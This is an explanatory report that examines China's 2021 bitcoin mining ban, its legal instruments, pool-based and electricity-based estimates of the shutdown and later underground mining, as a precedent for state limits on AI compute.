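# China's 2021 cryptocurrency mining ban as a precedent for restricting compute

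## How bitcoin mining works and what China banned in 2021

In May and June 2021 Chinese officials ordered the country's bitcoin mines to close. Bitcoin is a digital currency, and its "mines" are halls full of computers. China had more of them at the time than any other country. The ban is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some proposals for governing AI would have states limit compute, meaning computing power and the chips, buildings and electricity that supply it. Other governments, including Iran's and Russia's, have also banned mining, but in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, an economic study of China's ban, George, Han and Salvo (2026) rate it as by far the most consequential. Recorded mining in China fell to zero within about two months, but some later resumed in breach of the ban, so both optimists and pessimists about limits on compute can find support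 in the case.

How useful the ban is as a precedent for restricting compute depends on what kind of computing bitcoin mining involved and on what officials prohibited, which was less uniform than the phrase "China's ban" suggests.

### The guessing contest

Bitcoin has no central bank. Thousands of computers around the world each keep a copy of its ledger, the list of all payments ever made. New payments enter the ledger in batches called blocks, and miners compete to add the next one. A miner gathers a batch of pending payments, attaches an arbitrary number, and runs both through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a random-looking string of set length. If the result, read as a number, falls below a certain target, the miner wins. Otherwise, the miner changes the attached number and tries again. The other computers check a winning result with a single calculation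 and add the block to their copies, and the miner collects a reward, which in 2021 was 6.25 new bitcoins plus fees.

No known method is better than blind guessing, so miners compete on hash rate, the number of guesses they make per second. The hash rate of a country or the whole network is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

The total prize does not grow with the effort. Bitcoin's software moves the target about every two weeks so that a block appears roughly every ten minutes, however many machines are at work. That makes about 144 blocks a day, and for any one miner

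expected daily reward = (own hash rate ÷ network hash rate) × 144 × 6.25 bitcoins.

A miner with 1% of the world's hash rate could expect nine bitcoins a day in 2021. If every miner bought twice as many machines, nobody would earn a bitcoin more. The formula has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to suppress mining: when part of the network goes dark, every machine still running earns more. By July 2021, according to Ma, in *China's cryptocurrency regulations will propel similar regulations globally*, the network's hash rate had dropped to about half its May peak, so a rig that stayed on was earning about twice as many bitcoins as before. (The price of a bitcoin had also fallen by about half from its high, which took away most of the gain in money.)

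Once a mine's owner has paid for the machines, nearly all the remaining expense is electricity, because mining needs no raw material and few staff. Miners compete for a fixed prize, so they keep adding machines as long as the expected reward exceeds the power bill, and the owner with the cheapest electricity is the last to switch off. The IMF (2021) quoted a Cambridge University estimate that bitcoin mining worldwide used about 73 terawatt-hours a year, twice the consumption of Denmark.

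A bitcoin mining rig is built around an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip that computes one hash function very fast and has little other use. Most rigs came from China, and by 2018 a single Beijing company, Bitmain, made about 70% of those in use for bitcoin. Some other currencies, of which Ethereum was the largest, were designed for graphics processors (GPUs), general-purpose chips that also do AI work. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, which left many GPUs idle. George and colleagues found that the hash rates of other GPU-mined currencies jumped within days, as owners switched their GPUs to them, while bitcoin's hardly moved. By contrast, the owner of an idle bitcoin rig can run it somewhere else, sell it to someone who will, or scrap it.

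At the start of 2021, bitcoin's network made about 150 quintillion guesses a second (150 EH/s). A rig making 100 trillion guesses a second would have made one in every 1.5 million of them, and at 144 blocks a day its owner would have waited more than 28 years, on average, for a win. Almost all miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that combines its members' guesses and shares out the rewards in proportion to the work each has done, giving them a small, steady income. The pool's operator sees the internet address from which each member connects, and most estimates of where mining takes place are based on these addresses.

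### Where the mines stood

George and colleagues cite an estimate that 77% of the world's bitcoin mining took place in China in 2018. That share had fallen to 46% by April 2021, still well ahead of any other country's. Nearly 90% of China's mining was in four places in the west and north: Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where power comes largely from coal, and Sichuan and Yunnan, where it comes largely from hydropower. All four produced more electricity than they used, and mines are convenient buyers for a surplus because they can be built next to power stations and run day and night.

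Miners moved their machines across China twice a year to use the cheapest power. Sichuan and Yunnan held 63% of Chinese hash rate in the wet summer months, when reservoirs in the south-west filled and power there was cheapest, but only 30% in the dry winter. Miners therefore had long experience of moving their operations.

Local governments had helped attract the miners. Hoping for jobs and better growth figures, some offered tax relief and cheap power to mining sites presented as data centres or cloud-computing firms. In August 2020, Inner Mongolia's industry department told the regional power company to stop giving discounts to 21 mining farms. The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face higher electricity prices* (2020) listed Bitmain and China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, among the owners. Officials in one of the four regions therefore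 already had a list of large mines, and some control over their power prices, nine months before the ban.

### The orders of spring 2021

Beijing had come close to acting earlier. In April 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, published a draft of its catalogue for industrial restructuring, which sorts industries into those to encourage, restrict or eliminate. Mok (2019), in *National Development and Reform Commission, Catalogue for Guiding the Adjustment of the Industrial Structure*, noted that the draft listed mining among the industries to eliminate but encouraged blockchain information services. The Block's *China decides to not eliminate crypto mining industry in a new final plan* reported that the final version left mining out. This change gave miners some reason to think official hostility would pass.

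The first move of 2021 came from the government of Inner Mongolia, which published draft measures against mining in February as part of an effort to meet its energy targets. Accounts differ on how far the measures went. George and colleagues describe a ban on new projects that left existing mines running, but the region's energy-saving programme also called for closing all mining projects, and by June the trade press was describing an all-out ban that had taken effect in May. Inner Mongolia therefore doesn't provide a clear starting date for the ban.

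National policy turned against mining on 21 May 2021, when the Financial Stability and Development Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, pledged to crack down on bitcoin mining and trading. The pledge was part of a statement issued after a meeting chaired by vice-premier Liu He. Ma points out that the State Council had never before explicitly targeted mining. The statement gave no definition or scale of penalties, but it signalled to the provinces that they had to issue orders of their own.

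Inner Mongolia responded on 25 May with eight measures to "resolutely" combat and punish mining, which seem to have been proposals at that stage. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reported that one region had proposed tough penalties that week for companies engaged in mining, shortly after opening a platform for the public to report them. The date is consistent with that region being Inner Mongolia.

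The 9 June order usually cited as Xinjiang's ban applied only to mining companies in the Zhundong area, a centre of the industry in the region. It came from the government of Changji, one of Xinjiang's prefectures. The companies had to shut down by two o'clock that afternoon, according to Forkast's *Hashrate drops as Chinese crypto mining ban extended to more provinces*. In the same week, Qinghai province told its local authorities to close the cryptocurrency mines in their areas.

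Yunnan followed on 12 June, when its energy bureau said it would cut off power to miners and shut down any firm that broke the new rules.

Sichuan acted last, on 18 June, four weeks after the statement in Beijing. Its government had been lenient until then, and some miners had planned around that. BTC.top, a large Chinese pool, told Forkast in June that it was concentrating its Chinese machines in Sichuan, where the wet season was at its height. Ye and Feng, in *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining operations*, described the joint notice that ended this leniency. The provincial development and reform commission and the energy bureau addressed it chiefly to electricity companies, ordering them to "screen, clean up and terminate" mining and to stop supplying it at once. Local authorities could no longer approve new mines. Officials had already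 identified 26 suspected projects. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) said these would close only once the suspicion was confirmed, whereas Verdict reported that the Sichuan branch of the State Grid, the national electricity utility, demanded closure by that Sunday, two days after the notice.

Officials in Yunnan and Sichuan penalized mines by cutting off their electricity, and power companies were to carry out much of the work. Officials did not have to win a court case before disconnecting a mine.

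### The national notice and the industrial catalogue

China issued a detailed national notice only in September 2021, when the large mines had already closed. The NDRC, the central bank and nine other authorities dated their *Notice on Rectifying Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* 3 September and published it on 24 September. It covered virtual currencies in general, including Ethereum as well as bitcoin. *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (China Justice Observer, 2021) summarises the official definition of mining as the use of special mining machines to calculate and produce virtual currencies. This definition fits a bitcoin rig exactly but a GPU less well, since the same card can switch between mining and lawful work.

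The notice prohibited new mines and any investment in them. For existing mines, the eleven authorities asked for an accelerated but orderly exit, on a timetable, with attention to labour contracts and the safety of bank loans. The central government was to coordinate, provincial governments bore overall responsibility, and cities and counties carried out the policy. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), a summary on the government's website, the prohibition on new mines was also to count in the assessment of how well governments saved energy, so officials who let new mines appear risked a worse assessment.

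Most of the remaining provisions applied to those who supply or support mines. Power generators could not sell to miners, either through the grid or by a dedicated line. The notice specifically mentioned small hydropower companies, whose plants are an obvious choice for miners who want to stay off the grid. Mines could not buy electricity on the power market, and new applications for a power connection were to undergo strict checks. Banks were to refuse new loans and recover old ones, and local governments were to end tax relief and other support. Data centre operators had to declare that they would not mine, and nobody was to promote a mine as a contribution to the digital economy. Like the 2019 draft catalogue, the notice distinguished mining from blockchain, big data and cloud computing, which the government wanted to keep.

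The notice also set an electricity surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour for mines being phased out and allowed provinces to charge more. Inner Mongolia chose 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan, on top of ordinary commercial rates of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 yuan. A Sichuan miner on the commercial rate would have paid about four times as much as before, too much for any ordinary mine to survive. Since power companies were not allowed to sell electricity to mines, the surcharge makes sense only if officials expected some mines to keep running for a while.

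The notice did not make mining a crime. In Chinese law it is a "normative document", which is binding in practice but ranks below statutes, administrative regulations and even ministerial rules. Prosecutors could charge miners only with existing offences, such as money laundering. Provinces could add their own sanctions, and Zhejiang provided for the confiscation of mining equipment.

The courts also hindered mining by refusing to enforce miners' contracts. In one case, a company sued in Beijing for about 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income after repeated power failures had stopped its hosted machines. The court rejected the claim, ruling that the contract was void from the start because it offended against public order and good morals, although the parties had signed it in June 2020, when mining was legal. The Supreme People's Court published the ruling in February 2023 as a model for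 other judges. The other model ruling came from a county court in Sichuan and involved a man who had bought three defective rigs in October 2021, after the notice. He got his 62,000 yuan back, the seller got the rigs back, and the court confiscated nothing. Miners thus lost legal protection against cheating suppliers and unreliable hosts, which makes business harder, though partners who trust each other can manage without that protection.

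Shanghai applied the national notice to individual data centres. In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization sent every data-centre operator in the city its *Notice on Signing Credit Pledges Not to Take Part in Virtual Currency "Mining"* (2022). Operators had to inspect their premises at once, stop any mining by themselves or their customers, and return a stamped pledge by 25 June. The city would record the pledge, and whether the operator kept it, in its public credit database. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and "credit punishment", meaning the disadvantages of a bad entry in that database.

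In parallel, the NDRC amended its catalogue to blacklist mining, a step it had decided against in 2019. It sought comments on the change from 21 October to 21 November 2021. By then, China Daily reported, it had also added mining to the draft negative list for market access, which names the industries closed to investors. The commission approved the amendment on 27 December, according to China Banking News, and announced it on 10 January 2022. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 52/2022* (2022) gives 30 December as the date the amendment was promulgated and took effect. Huanqiu's *Weaving a tight net of prevention to eliminate virtual currency "mining"* explained that the catalogue now listed mining under outdated production processes and equipment. The same blacklist included makers of disposable tableware, according to the South China Morning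 Post's *China puts cryptocurrency mining on industrial blacklist in final step to eliminate the activity*.

The catalogue guides investors, banks and local planners. The National Development and Reform Commission's (NDRC) *Catalogue for Guiding Industrial Restructuring (2024 edition)* defines the eliminated class as backward processes, equipment and products that, among other faults, seriously waste resources or hinder the country's carbon targets, though this does not show whether carbon was Beijing's real concern in 2021. Under 2005 rules, nobody may invest in an industry in this class, banks must not lend to it, and the authorities may raise its electricity price until it is gone. Such an industry normally also gets a deadline for closing, but Forkast observed that the NDRC set none for mining. The listing still gave the ban a firmer basis than the September notice alone, because officials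 and judges could now rely on a standing instrument of industrial policy.

### The ban on trading

China's restrictions on trading cryptocurrencies are older than its mining ban and have a different legal basis, though news reports often conflate the two. The central bank and other ministries issued bans in 2013 and 2017. The 2017 ban closed domestic exchanges and drove large ones such as Binance and Huobi abroad, though Chinese investors kept trading on foreign platforms. The 2017 rules did not cover mining, so for almost four years Chinese companies could still lawfully mine bitcoin, even though no exchange in the country could lawfully sell it.

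The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading and Speculation*, as the central bank titles it in English, is separate from the mining notice and bans trading. It is dated 15 September 2021 and signed by ten bodies, including the supreme court, the chief prosecutor's office and the police ministry, but not the NDRC. It is addressed to the provincial governments and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs its own towns and farms in Xinjiang. It makes many activities illegal finance, including exchanging virtual currency for money or other virtual currency, issuing tokens to raise funds, dealing in derivatives, and providing prices and information for trading. Foreign exchanges may not serve Chinese residents over the internet, and their staff inside China are liable if they do. Banks and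 payment companies may not open accounts or clear payments for such business. The penalties are heavier than any in the mining notice and include criminal prosecution. Investors whose deals violate public order must bear their own losses.

This text mentions mining only once, where the central bank and the internet regulator promise to improve their technology for tracking "the mining, trading, and exchange of virtual currency". Its list of illegal activities does not name mining, although the list ends with a catch-all that an official could interpret to include it. So a person who ran mining rigs in Sichuan in 2022 was breaching industrial and energy policy, and risked losing their power supply, being charged very high electricity prices and having contracts that no court would uphold. Selling the coins for yuan was a separate breach, which other authorities handled and which could lead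 to prison.

The authorities have been concerned with trading ever since. On 28 November 2025 the People's Bank of China called together thirteen bodies, this time including the NDRC. Its account of the meeting, *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (2025), was again about speculation.

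## What mining-pool data show about the shutdown and the return

No public register listed China's bitcoin mines before or after the ban. The usual figures for the ban's effect, including the fall to zero, come from a map of world mining that Cambridge University researchers compiled with the help of mining pools. The map relies on miners' internet addresses, which miners in China had good reason to disguise in the summer of 2021. However, the bitcoin ledger shows the world's total hash rate even if miners disguise their locations, and that total limits how much mining could have continued undetected in China.

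### How Cambridge built its map

The map began in May 2020, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *A deep dive into Bitcoin’s environmental impact*, as an addition to the university's index of bitcoin's electricity use. Its monthly figures start in September 2019. Under the method set out in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, each partner pool sorts its members' internet addresses by country, works out the average hash rate arriving from each, and sends Cambridge the breakdown but not the addresses. Cambridge merges the breakdowns into one sample and scales it up to the whole network:

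country's hash rate = country's share of the sample × hash rate of the whole network.

The partner pools handled between 32% and 38% of the world's hash rate, depending on the period. Three pools of Chinese origin, BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC, supplied data from the start. Foundry, whose members were mostly American, joined in February 2021, and ViaBTC stopped reporting after November 2021. The map's figure of 22% for China's share of world mining is therefore the share of these pools' hash rate that came from Chinese addresses. Cambridge assumes that the other two-thirds of the network was distributed in much the same way. It concedes that early editions of the map seemed biased towards China, but points out that the Chinese pools charged low fees, had many foreign members and kept servers around the world.

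The whole-network figure in the formula does not depend on the pools. The odds that a single guess wins follow from the target, which is public, so anyone can estimate the number of guesses from the number of blocks:

network hash rate = blocks found × average guesses needed per block ÷ seconds elapsed.

Miners can hide where their machines are, but they earn bitcoins only by helping to find blocks, and every block is recorded on a public ledger. The network's total computing power can therefore be estimated from how often blocks are found and how difficult they are to find. The estimate is noisy over short periods because finding a block is a matter of luck. Chance typically shifts it by about 8% on an ordinary day, with about 144 blocks, but by less than 2% over a month, with more than 4,000.

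The map relies on internet addresses, which can put miners in the wrong place. Some miners connect through a virtual private network (VPN) or a proxy, a relay that passes on their traffic under its own address, and the pool then records the relay's location. Cambridge found this problem before the ban, when one pool's records showed too much mining in the coastal province of Zhejiang, and corrected for it by spreading Zhejiang's hash rate over the other Chinese provinces in that pool's records. Miners normally have a reason to avoid distant relays, because a slower connection can delay a winning result, which may then lose to a rival's and earn nothing. Cambridge therefore considers the distortion moderate except after a sudden shock that changes what miners fear, and it gives China's ban as an example.

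### From 75% to zero and back to 21%

China's share of bitcoin mining was falling well before any national order against mining. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), an account of the Cambridge data up to August 2021, put it at 75.53% in September 2019, 65% in April 2020 and 46% in April 2021, a loss of about one and a half percentage points a month. Foundry's arrival may account for part of the later decline, because an American pool brings American miners into the sample. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) raised this possibility but treated the trend as real and linked it to the growing role of institutional investors in North America. If the trend was real, China would probably have lost more of its share after 2021 even without a ban.

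The map shows practically no mining in mainland China in July and August 2021. For September, it shows 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total, which immediately put China back in second place, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Cambridge concluded that substantial underground mining had become established in China in breach of the ban.

| Share of world hash rate on the Cambridge map | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
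|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The network as a whole recovered quickly. Its hash rate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, was back to 193.64 EH/s on 21 December, and set a record of 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. The United States gained most. American mining had already grown from 15.74 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.18 in June, then rose to 42.74 in August and 70.97 in January 2022. Kazakhstan's hash rate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners there to stop for a time, and the government raised their taxes and began to pursue unregistered mines.

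The pool data cannot show how much of this growth came from machines moved out of China, because a rig that connects from Texas may have come from Sichuan or straight from the factory. Trade records are more useful for that question. Rauchs took the speed of the recovery as a sign that miners had redeployed some Chinese equipment abroad.

Another measure suggests that the disruption outlasted the summer. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how evenly block production was shared among participants in bitcoin and in Ethereum, whose miners used GPUs. After the ban, the evenness of bitcoin's block production fell relative to Ethereum's by 0.21 bits of Shannon entropy (a measure of spread), from a level of about 3.7, and took more than six months to recover. The paper attributes this to bitcoin's single-purpose rigs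 being harder to redeploy than GPUs. It dates the ban to 15 May, six days before the State Council committee's statement. The paper counts block producers, not countries, so its result supports the view that many machines stopped but does not estimate how many kept running in China.

### Was the zero real?

Cambridge itself doubts that Chinese mining vanished for two months and then returned at full size in the third. Finding or building sites that the authorities cannot trace takes time, and 30 EH/s would require about 300,000 rigs, each making 100 trillion guesses a second. Cambridge thinks it more likely that many miners carried on secretly in July and August behind foreign relays, then grew more confident and switched to relays inside China, which put them back on the map.

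The August map showed Ireland with 4.68% of the world's hash rate and Germany with 4.48%, together about 11 EH/s, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country. He attributed their shares to miners connecting through relays there. Some of those miners may not have been Chinese, and other miners may have used relays in countries with real mines, where they would go unnoticed.

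Rauchs reported that the network's total hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the crackdown, and inferred that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time. The Block calculated from a fall of more than 50%, from a peak of 180 EH/s in mid-May to just under 90 EH/s at the end of June, that China's share must have been 50% to 60%. Both calculations assume much of what needs proving. The size of the fall gives China's earlier share if the whole fall came from China and no miners there kept running. But the fall can confirm that none kept running only if the earlier share is known from another source.

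The pool data put China's share of mining at 46% in April, which is higher than the 38% fall in the network's hash rate in June. The difference leaves room for hidden mining, and monthly averages show roughly how much. (Single days are unreliable for this, because a fall from 180 to the 57.47 EH/s of 27 June would be a loss of two-thirds, more than all of China's mining on any of these estimates, and the lowest day in a bad month is nearly always an unlucky one as well.) Dividing a country's hash rate by its share gives the world total, so the American figures imply a network average of 120 EH/s in June and 121 in August, and China's figures imply 137 in September. Rauchs also reported a recovery of 20% over July and August. Working back from August gives about 101 EH/s at the low point, around the start of July, and about 162 before the June fall. These two numbers are reconstructions, but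 the second fits between the 150 EH/s or so of January and The Block's peak.

What remains is subtraction:

hidden mining in China = network total − mining abroad before the ban − growth abroad since then.

The table leaves out the last term, so its figures are the most hidden mining the totals allow, provided total mining abroad did not shrink. One column uses the pools' figure for China's earlier share, and the other uses the top of The Block's range, which is probably too high because it compares a peak with a low.

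| EH/s | If China had 46% before the ban | If China had 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese mining before the ban | 75 | 97 |
| Mining abroad before the ban | 88 | 65 |
| Room for hidden mining, start of July | 13 | 36 |
| Room for hidden mining, August | 33 | 56 |

On the pools' figure, no more than about a sixth of Chinese mining, or 13 EH/s, could have survived at the low point. The United States alone had been adding some 2 EH/s a month since January. That growth would account for about 5 of the 13 EH/s and leave a tenth of China's earlier hash rate, before counting growth in any other country. Even on the figures most favourable to hidden mining, more than 60% of China's hash rate stopped. At least 62 EH/s shut down within about six weeks of the mid-May peak. That is more than 600,000 rigs at 100 trillion guesses a second each, and more still if many of the rigs were older and slower.

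The August figures are harder to interpret because machines were also starting up abroad by then. The upper limit on hidden mining in China rises to 33 EH/s. If the map is accurate for the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia, those three countries had added about 27 EH/s since April, which leaves about 6 EH/s for hidden mining in China and genuine growth everywhere else. But the September figures suggest that the map was wrong about these countries or others. Between August and September, the network grew by 16 EH/s while China's recorded hash rate grew by 30 EH/s. On the map, the rest of the world therefore fell from 121 to 106 EH/s in a single month, although mining in Kazakhstan was still increasing. Foreign miners are unlikely to have switched off that much capacity, so about 15 EH/s that the map placed abroad in August was probably already in China.

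That figure depends on how Cambridge scaled up its pool data, however. In September the partner pools handled about 52 EH/s, only about 12 of it from Chinese addresses. The other 18 or so of China's 30 EH/s is Cambridge's assumption about pools it could not see. If underground miners preferred the partner pools, three of which had Chinese roots, the true total was smaller, and rigs that started up in September might account for it. Hidden sites take time to set up, as Cambridge notes, which makes such a sudden start less likely but does not rule it out.

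Most likely, Chinese mining fell by four-fifths or more by the start of July, some of it resumed during the summer behind foreign IP addresses, and by August between 10 and 30 EH/s was running, or roughly 15% to 40% of the level before the ban. The map's figure of zero is almost certainly wrong for August but close to correct for the start of July. The authorities therefore did shut down nearly all of the industry for a few weeks, but could not keep it shut through the summer.

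The map may also have understated China's mining after September. In the May 2022 release, Ireland still had 1.97% of the world total and Germany 3.06%, though Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either country. Some of the miners with Irish and German IP addresses may have been in China and more cautious than other miners there.

### Shares and levels

Between September 2021 and January 2022, China's hash rate rose from 30.5 EH/s to 39.6, but its share of the network fell from 22.29% to 21.11% because the network as a whole grew faster, from about 137 EH/s to about 188. Similarly, Kazakhstan's hash rate rose from about 22 EH/s in August to 24.79 in January, while its share fell from 18.1% to 13.2%. Because a country's share also depends on how fast mining grows or shrinks elsewhere, its hash rate is a better guide to enforcement. Hash rate is still an imperfect measure, since a mine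 that replaces old machines with new ones can make more guesses with fewer machines and less electricity.

The samples listed in Cambridge's methodology end in January 2022, and estimates for recent years come from Hashrate Index, a commercial source. It belongs to Luxor, which runs a mining pool, trades mining machines and sells firmware, the software built into a rig. *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes Hashrate Index's country figures as a weighted blend of pool data, machine sales and the spread of firmware. This has an advantage over Cambridge's method because a relay that hides a rig's IP address doesn't hide its sale. But the data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the weights or repeat the calculation, and underground miners have good reason to stay out of sales records too.

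Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% of world hashrate for the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 145 EH/s, behind only the United States and Russia. The updates come out at the start of the quarter in their title, so this one describes the network around the beginning of October. The trade newsletter Miner Weekly was discussing it by 9 October, in *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025). Philpot (2026) continued the series under the same title.

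| Hashrate Index update | China's share | China's hash rate (EH/s) | World hash rate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 13.8% | 125 | about 905 |
| Q4 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | about 1,030 |
| Q1 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | 1,066 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.0% | 120 | 1,004 |
| Q3 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | 940 |

(The world totals for 2025 follow from dividing countries' hash rates by their shares.)

In the autumn of 2025, China's hashrate rose 16% in one quarter, but its share of the global total barely moved because hashrate in the rest of the world grew almost as fast. Miner Weekly called the change a modest rise, which is true only of the share.

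The choice of measure matters even more over the whole period since the ban, and neither share nor level is a fair measure of the ban's effect. China's share of global hash rate fell from 46% to 14% in four and a half years, which suggests that the ban suppressed most of the mining it was meant to remove, but the share was already falling before 2021. China's hash rate nearly doubled, from about 75 EH/s before the ban to 145 EH/s in October 2025, which suggests that the ban failed completely, but the increase owes a good deal to better machines. Electricity use would be a sounder measure of the underground industry's size, but it is harder to observe. If Hashrate Index is anywhere near right, underground miners kept buying machines, because a few old rigs left over from 2021 could not have produced 145 EH/s.

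The series is too rough to support conclusions from small movements. China's recent levels are all multiples of five, so a quarterly change of 5 EH/s may be mostly rounding. Some jumps may reflect better coverage rather than more mining. When the estimate for Pakistan rose from 0.3 to 4 EH/s in one quarter, Philpot acknowledged that Hashrate Index might have started detecting mines it had previously missed. The commentary also sometimes contradicts the numbers. In the second-quarter update, Philpot listed China among the countries losing share and blamed shutdowns the previous December, but the update's ranking showed China slightly up from January.

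### The fall in 2026

Between January and July 2026, the estimate for China's hash rate fell from 125 to 115 EH/s. In the third-quarter update, Philpot named economics as the main cause of the fall in world hash rate, but also wrote that enforcement in Xinjiang was still draining underground capacity. The figures fit the economic explanation better. China's hash rate fell by only 8%, compared with 12% for the world and 14% for the United States, where mining is legal and hash rate fell from 400 to 345 EH/s. China's share therefore rose despite its ban and active inspectors, and there is no extra Chinese loss to attribute to enforcement.

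The drop in bitcoin's price accounts for much of the fall. By mid-2026 the price was about 50% below its October 2025 high, and income per unit of hashing was near its record low. In the second-quarter update, Philpot estimated that machines totaling 252 EH/s were idle, most of them older models that earned less than their electricity cost. Miners in China switch off such machines for the same reason as miners in Texas, so someone who sees only the totals could mistake an unprofitable mine for one that the police had closed.

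AI accounts for some of the remaining rise in China's share of hash rate. AI companies want the buildings and high-capacity power connections that large bitcoin mines have, and listed mining companies had announced AI and similar computing contracts worth more than $70 billion by the third quarter. As these companies convert sites, hash rate drops in the countries where they operate, above all the United States. Most underground miners in China can hardly sign a public contract to host an AI company, so China's share rises even if no one there adds machines. *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* (inbitcoinwetrust, 2026), a newsletter that reported Hashrate Index's update of 5 October, put the American figure at 335 EH/s, down from 389 a year earlier, with the world total steady at 941. It also cautioned that such estimates do not track machines from one country to another or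 separate the effect of AI from that of poor margins.

World hash rate recovered from the decline in October 2026, climbing back above 1,000 EH/s to its highest level since early March, according to Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026). One possible reason was that small and medium-sized miners were buying used rigs from the big companies and running them elsewhere. A glut of cheap used rigs makes it harder for a government to suppress mining because it lowers the cost of starting again after a raid.

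Enforcement more plausibly explains the previous quarter's drop. Between October 2025 and January 2026, China's estimated hash rate fell from 145 to 125 EH/s, while that of the United States rose by 3% and the world total by about 4%. Price and AI affected miners everywhere, so they do not explain why China was the only one of the three largest mining countries to decline. If China had kept pace with the world, it would have reached about 150 EH/s. The shortfall of about 25 EH/s equals a sixth of the underground industry. The timing fits the inspections in Xinjiang that December. By July, China had regained only 0.5 of the 2.4 percentage points of world hash rate it had lost, and only because mining elsewhere was shrinking faster.

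## What electricity and trade statistics show

A miner in Yunnan can send guesses through a relay in Ireland, but the rig still draws its power in Yunnan. Researchers can therefore use electricity statistics to check the shutdown without relying on internet addresses, and customs records to help trace where the machines went. George and colleagues, three economists in Singapore, used both in their study of August 2026. Their results support the view that a lot of mining really stopped in 2021. But the numbers are much less certain than they look, and the study probably understates how much of mining's electricity use reappeared in other countries.

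### Comparing provinces

China uses more electricity almost every year, so a plain before-and-after comparison could miss the closure of even a large industry. George and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places hit by a policy with the change over the same period in places not hit:

effect of the ban = change in mining provinces − change in other provinces.

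The mining provinces are Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and Yunnan. The other 27 provinces are used to estimate what would have happened without the ban. The monthly figures run from January 2018 to July 2023, covering 40 months before the ban and 27 months from May 2021 onwards. Cambridge's map of internet addresses is used only to choose the four mining provinces, so miners who used relays to hide their locations after the ban cannot distort the result.

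The subtraction works only if the two groups would have moved together without the ban, but cold northern provinces and rainy southern ones have different seasonal patterns. The regression therefore gives each province its own normal level for each calendar month, which accounts for winter heating and the wet season. It also adjusts for the weather, for anything that affected all provinces equally in a given month, and for a straight-line growth trend in each province. The difference that remains after May 2021 counts as the effect of the ban. George and colleagues found no sign that the mining provinces were already diverging from the others in the year before the ban, which makes the comparison more credible.

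On this measure the ban cut electricity use by an average of 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month in each mining province, about 5% of the earlier level. For the four together the fall was 4,679 GWh a month, which the study puts at 0.59% of national consumption and compares with the electricity use of Portugal. The average conceals large differences between provinces. (The last column divides by the 730 hours in an average month, to show the size of a load that runs day and night.)

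| Province | Change in monthly electricity use (GWh) | Equivalent steady load (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 | −3.9 |
| Yunnan | −1,738 | −2.4 |
| Xinjiang | −444 | −0.6 |
| Sichuan | +354 | +0.5 |

Power generation statistics give some independent support. Generation from fossil fuels, mostly coal, fell by 953 GWh a month in each mining province relative to non-mining provinces. Two very large dams came into service in Sichuan and Yunnan around the time of the ban and might have displaced coal there, but the estimated fall is slightly larger after accounting for hydropower capacity. Coal generation also fell in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, where hydropower capacity hardly changed.

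### Is the estimate plausible?

A fall of 4,679 GWh a month is a steady load of 6.4 GW, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. Estimates of how much power Chinese mines used before the ban are similar. *Is China's Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining's emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?* (Mellor, 2021) cites a Cambridge figure of 121 terawatt-hours a year for bitcoin mining worldwide. China's 46% share of that would be 56 terawatt-hours a year, which is also 6.4 GW.

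The match is partly luck, because estimates of Chinese mining's power use vary widely. Mellor also quotes Rystad Energy, a research firm, which put it at 86 terawatt-hours in 2020, or 9.8 GW. The lower Cambridge figure that the IMF quoted, 73 terawatt-hours worldwide, would give only 3.8 GW for China. The electricity estimate is even less certain. Its standard error is 669 GWh per province, so the 95% confidence interval for the four provinces combined runs from a fall of nearly 14 GW to a rise of just under 1 GW. If the ban had no effect, a result this large would occur by chance slightly less than one time in ten. A variant of the method, which weights the other provinces to resemble the mining provinces more closely before the ban, gives a slightly smaller fall of 1,039 GWh per province that is significant at the stricter one-in-twenty level.

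Even these ranges may be too narrow, because standard errors of this kind tend to be too small when a policy affects only a few places. The problem is worst for single provinces. The study reports a standard error of only 154 GWh for Inner Mongolia's fall, but data from one province can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of whatever else happened there at the same time.

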